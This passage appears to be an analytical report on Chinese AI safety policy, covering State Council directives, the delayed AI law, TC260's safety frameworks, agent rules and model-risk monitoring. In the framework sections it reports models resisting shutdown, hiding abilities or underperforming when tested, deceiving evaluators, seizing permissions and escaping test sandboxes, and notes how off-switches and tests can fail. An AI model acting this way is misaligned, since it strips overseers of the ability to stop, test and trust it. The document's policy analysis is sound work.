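| 16 October | State Council meeting | Measures by industry, category and grade; risk assessment; safety bottom line | Adds grading by industry; drops the formula and "controllable" |

None of these texts combines loss of control with a specific regulatory tool. Xi named the danger, and the June meeting covered testing and certification, but the October texts mention neither. An omission is not necessarily a retreat, since meeting summaries give AI only a few sentences and the State Council may have decided more than it published. Xi's wording also persists in a lower-level document, the third version of TC260's safety framework.

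The October reference to industries is more informative because it suggests how the State Council wants to sort risks. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, told National Business Daily that AI systems for medicine, finance, energy and government should undergo compulsory safety tests before use, with lighter rules for office software and entertainment. That was his own proposal, but it is a natural way to carry out the instruction. It would work well for a hospital diagnostic tool but less well for a general-purpose model, whose ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is the same whichever industry buys it.

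The October meeting was mainly about getting AI into use. Yicai, a business news outlet, reported that nearly half of AI Plus applications were stuck at the pilot stage.

### The AI law

A national AI law could impose duties on developers directly, which the State Council's opinions and meetings cannot. The State Council first announced plans for such a law in 2023. By 2025, its annual legislative plan no longer named the law and referred only to legislation for AI's "healthy development". Chambers, a legal guide, describes this as a shift away from a comprehensive, standalone law.

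In October 2025, meanwhile, the legislature added a short clause on AI, Article 20, to the existing Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to supporting AI innovation, but also to strengthening ethical oversight and monitoring risk and security more closely. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed compliance obligations but gives regulators a statutory basis for later AI rules.

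On 11 May 2026, the State Council returned to the idea of a comprehensive AI law. In the preface to its legislative plan for the year, it promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development, along with rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. But the full list of projects, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), contains no AI law. The State Council planned to submit 14 draft laws to the legislature that year and was preparing 28 more. It also listed 24 regulations to write or revise. The plan names a drafting body for each of the 14 bills but not for the promised AI legislation. An AI law could still be added under a final category for other projects that the Party leadership or the State Council assigns. Xinhua's official English summary, *China outlines legislative priorities for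 2026* (2026), does not mention AI.

Chinese legal scholars have tried to fill the gap with their own drafts. Groups at the China University of Political Science and Law and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) each produced a model law of about 30 pages. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law", which AI Safety in China describes as deliberately abstract. The law's lead author, Chen Kun, wants separate statutes on risk, innovation and government use of AI to supply the detail. Caixin reported another draft, from Zhejiang University, in October.

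The Nanjing draft would ban some uses of AI, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. It classes other activities as high-risk because of where they take place, such as in courts, hospitals or critical infrastructure. It also covers systems whose capabilities might trigger systemic risk, a category that could include frontier models. But the capabilities it lists include large-scale dissemination, deep synthesis and "social mobilization". The last resembles the CAC's existing test for which AI services must register, and the list concerns a system's influence on society more than whether people can stop it.

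Zhou Hui, who led the CASS draft, has made the proposal that bears most directly on catastrophic risk. In a journal essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, he cited warnings from leading AI scientists that superintelligent systems with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. He argued that the State Council should have explicit legal authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. The State Council could presumably stop a Chinese AI project now if it was determined to, but a statutory power would settle in advance who decides and on what grounds, and might make officials quicker to act. Zhou saw this power as a further measure to follow a comprehensive law, so China would have to pass that law first.

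Zhou argues more broadly that AI's risks are too systemic for China to develop first and regulate later, and that its current mix of principles and low-level rules is fragmented and poorly enforced. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against one, saying that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. A short basic law like Nanjing's would partly meet that objection, but it would again leave frontier risk to whichever body writes the detailed rules.

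Official support for a law grew in the second half of the year. In July Jiang Yi promised to speed up work on an "AI law", a name the State Council had dropped from its plans. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin. He also wanted safety standards and ethical norms to cover AI's whole life cycle. This would put the Five-Year Plan's life-cycle idea into standards, which might not bind companies. Neither man gave a date, and both work for a planning ministry whose main interest in AI is economic.

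The legislature next voted three days later, on 6 November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that lawmakers adopted new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, among other measures, but no AI law. They also amended 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law, whose phases resemble Xi's formula, but Xinhua did not describe the amendments. Lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Five-Year Plan had called for in March, although the government had not yet published a draft of a domestic AI law.

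## The safety framework that spells out loss of control

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework describes loss of control in far more detail than any State Council directive. It is guidance, not law, and carries no penalties of its own. The law scholar Wen Yuheng, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes it as a benchmark regulators may follow when supervising companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

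### From a future scenario to reported incidents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) puts loss of control last on its list of risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. The drafters imagined a future AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. They did not explain how a system might get from one step to the next. In a more concrete entry on weapons, they wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They proposed keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets and tracing what people use AI systems for.

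Version 2.0, which TC260 released with the national computer emergency response centre on 15 September 2025, added a trigger to the loss-of-control scenario. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the drafters now thought that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. The State Council's formula of monitoring, warning and response would be hard to apply to such a leap, because officials might get very little warning.

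Version 2.0 of the framework also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert interpretation later published on the CAC's website described the principle as a guard against risks to human survival and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose". In another explainer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that bringing existential risk into policy was one of the most important changes in 2.0.

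TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, treats loss of control as partly a present problem. According to its preface, AI already shows signs of self-accelerating development, with models that optimise and recursively improve themselves. The framework calls for attention to whether the technology will exceed human foresight and control. It also calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risk, and for prompt action against risks to human survival and development. The matching passage in version 1.0 covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights. The principle on loss of control now includes Xi's wording from July on laws and human control.

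In the new version, TC260 lists the safety risks of models, including taking permissions or resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, others that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and others that broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box does not name the models. The last description resembles a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face later analysed. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

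In two years, part of the loss-of-control problem moved from the end of a list of ethical worries to a list of technical faults that engineers can look for. TC260 presented no experiments of its own in the box, so it is better evidence of what the drafters took seriously than of how often models misbehave. They concluded that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations less reliable. Unreliable evaluations affect the rest of the framework, which relies heavily on testing, because a good test result is weak evidence of safety if a model can recognise the test and hide what it can do.

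Two months later, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

### Weak countermeasures, above all for open models

The framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures. For loss of control, version 2.0 calls for human control at critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep the final decision, and for "circuit breakers" or one-click controls in extreme situations. An off-switch is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the system cannot interfere with it, and the incidents in version 3.0 include models that did.

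The countermeasure for weapons has a similar gap. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 of the framework still proposes keeping dangerous data out of training. But the drafters also warned that terrorists could use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. A model that can search may find the material its developer left out of training.

Sheehan and Singer are most critical of the section on open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and alter. They consider 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models. The drafters warned that flaws in an open model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. The only remedy they offered was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer reasonably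 call unsatisfying. An assessment might find an accidental flaw before other companies build on the model, but it would not stop someone from retraining the model to do harm.

Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can disable an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy. It also criticises closed models, because the developer alone sets the safety rules and outsiders struggle to audit them. Wen says version 3.0 calls for stronger management of open-source safety. To avoid the problem, a developer would have to test for dangerous abilities before release and withhold the weights of a model that failed. This would be awkward for officials carrying out the State Council's instructions to support open-source communities.

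### How the grading works

Version 2.0 introduced a way to grade AI risks, and version 3.0 keeps it and devotes an annex to it. Assessors consider where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is, then match the safeguards to the grade. A chatbot that helps a few office workers write emails should need less supervision than an agent that manages a power grid.

The framework leaves each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme. Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes the resulting draft, which has five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". Assessors consider a risk's likelihood and potential damage across five areas: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition, and ethics. An application's overall grade is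 the strictest level that applies, so one major risk should be enough to put an otherwise harmless application in a high category.

This rule could be useful for catastrophic risk, since good scores elsewhere would not cancel out a severe danger. But the standard grades applications, and a new model that a company is still testing internally may have no users and no industry. Assessors would learn little about such a model from the dimensions of setting and scale, and only its level of intelligence would set it apart. Grading by likelihood is also difficult, because experts disagree most about how likely loss of control is. An assessor who thinks it improbable could give a low grade to a system that would do enormous damage if it escaped.

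### Agents, and the opinions of May 2026

Agents receive much more attention in version 3.0 than in the earlier versions. The annex on managing agent risks runs to nine pages in Chinese, three times as long as the annex on grading. The main text divides these risks into four groups.

| Part of the agent | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation or too much authority lead it to use tools or data it should not |
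| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands the user, strays from the task or has its goal hijacked |
| Tools and services | Attackers hijack or poison a tool, or corrupt the answers it returns |
| Memory | It keeps the wrong things, or attackers corrupt or steal what it remembers |

Most of these are familiar security problems, and many require an attacker. A separate entry on cyberattacks comes closer to loss of control in the strict sense. In it, TC260 describes an agent that breaks the rules to complete a legitimate task and attacks an outside system on its own initiative, without needing a malicious instruction.

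Government departments had begun to turn such concerns into policy before 3.0 came out. On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued the "Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents", according to *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The opinions list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Under the opinions, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions that an agent makes on its own.

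"Operational" loss of control is a more modest idea than the power-seeking AI in the framework. It would cover an agent that keeps buying shares after its owner has told it to stop. Geopolitechs' *China's First Policy Framework* also reads the opinions this way, arguing that officials worry less about AI becoming "too smart" than about the effects on society once agents can act independently. Still, an agent that ignores its user is a small-scale case of the same problem, and tools for interrupting it could help with more capable systems.

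AlgeriaTech reports that the opinions sort decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. The user's final say matters most for the last group, where the user may not learn of a decision until the agent has carried it out. If the agent has already sent money, for example, the right to overrule it is of little use.

AlgeriaTech also describes mandatory filing, testing before deployment and the ability to recall agents in healthcare, finance, transport and public safety. These controls would be stronger than any in the framework. But they appear only in opinions, so regulators would probably need a further regulation or standard to punish a company that skipped a test.

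### The people and tests behind the text

TC260 now has a working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and that its vice-chairs come from the national emergency response centre, a police research institute and two other technical bodies. At the first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways to recognise other countries' test results. His laboratory co-wrote the 2025 voluntary framework that sets red lines for dangerous capabilities, so he is well placed to bring such red lines into national standards.

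Four days later, the committee published more ordinary priorities for 2026, covering grading, companies' security capabilities, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Loss of control had no entry of its own, although work on agents could cover part of it. A later TC260 report on threats from agents proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. AI Safety in China found that the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but also included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

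The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. That ranking predates the incidents in 3.0, and CAICT may have changed its mind. It was not dismissing AI safety in general. Its January 2026 governance report begins with the AI Plus opinions and argues that wider adoption needs safety at its core. The report also says that AI is harder to test than earlier kinds of software and that defences are still exploratory.

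CAICT also tests models. According to Concordia AI, it found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. ChinAI reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its first round of safety assessments in 2026. A voluntary test can show which participants have good safeguards, but a developer with a dangerous model can choose not to enter.

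In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the new framework, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of guardrails. Li Yangchun, from a research institute that helped write 3.0, described a plan to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This could catch a company that exaggerated its results, but it would have trouble detecting a model that behaved well only during tests.

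Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month over the previous six months, with 11 research groups responsible for a substantial share. Some of the papers tested language models for power-seeking and self-awareness, two of the traits in version 1.0 of the framework, which TC260 published four months later. The drafters could therefore have drawn on Chinese research as well as foreign warnings. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on 14 July, with an interactive website.

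It also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates Chinese and foreign models independently of their developers. The platform gives each model a risk index in four areas and tracks the highest index any model has reached. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, in an edition published before the platform's July 2026 update, reports how much these highest indices rose over one year.

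| Area | Rise in the highest risk index over one year |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

A 50 percent rise means that the worst score so far was 50 percent higher than the worst score a year earlier. It does not mean that a disaster had become 50 percent more likely, or that the typical model had become more dangerous. The GPT and Claude families consistently scored low even though they are among the most capable, which suggests that the index reflects safeguards as well as ability. The Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in some areas and then improved.

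In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, possibly because developers have more practice at training models to refuse harmful requests than at checking whether a model follows instructions when it has no indication that it is being monitored. In August, after the platform's second version launched, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase was much faster than in the earlier edition, though the change of version makes a direct comparison risky.

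### Political content in the same framework

China Media Project objects that the Party's political goals remain central to Chinese AI policy and constrain the country's companies and scientists. It calls parts of the official idea of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". On this view, foreigners who welcome stricter Chinese safety standards may be welcoming stricter censorship.

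The framework gives the objection some support. Version 1.0 lists threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare". Version 3.0 counts foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk because they could interrupt supplies. Political and technical safety also overlap. TC260 worries about poor alignment and about prompts that get past a model's guardrails, and one of the harms it mentions is "illegal information", which in China can include political speech. A higher safety score may therefore not show whether a guardrail has become better at blocking weapons advice or at blocking political speech.

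The political motive may extend to agents. The Wire's *China's Landmark Framework for Agentic AI and Why It Matters* lists political control among the reasons for the May opinions, because agents acting across millions of interactions could challenge a system that depends on managing information.

But censorship does not explain the most specific technical entries. A model that resists shutdown or hides its abilities from testers is a problem whatever its developer's politics, and a censor would gain little from testing for either. These entries have also become more detailed as models have become more capable, as one would expect if the drafters were following the technology. As Sheehan and Singer point out, the Party has its own reason to care, because it could not control an AI that had escaped human control.

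The objection is stronger when applied to enforcement. Sheehan and Singer found that China's main reason for making binding AI rules had been to control politically sensitive content, while privacy, discrimination and jobs had mattered less. They did not expect this emphasis to change. China does not yet have a compulsory test for the shutdown and deception risks that TC260 warns about, as it does for political content.
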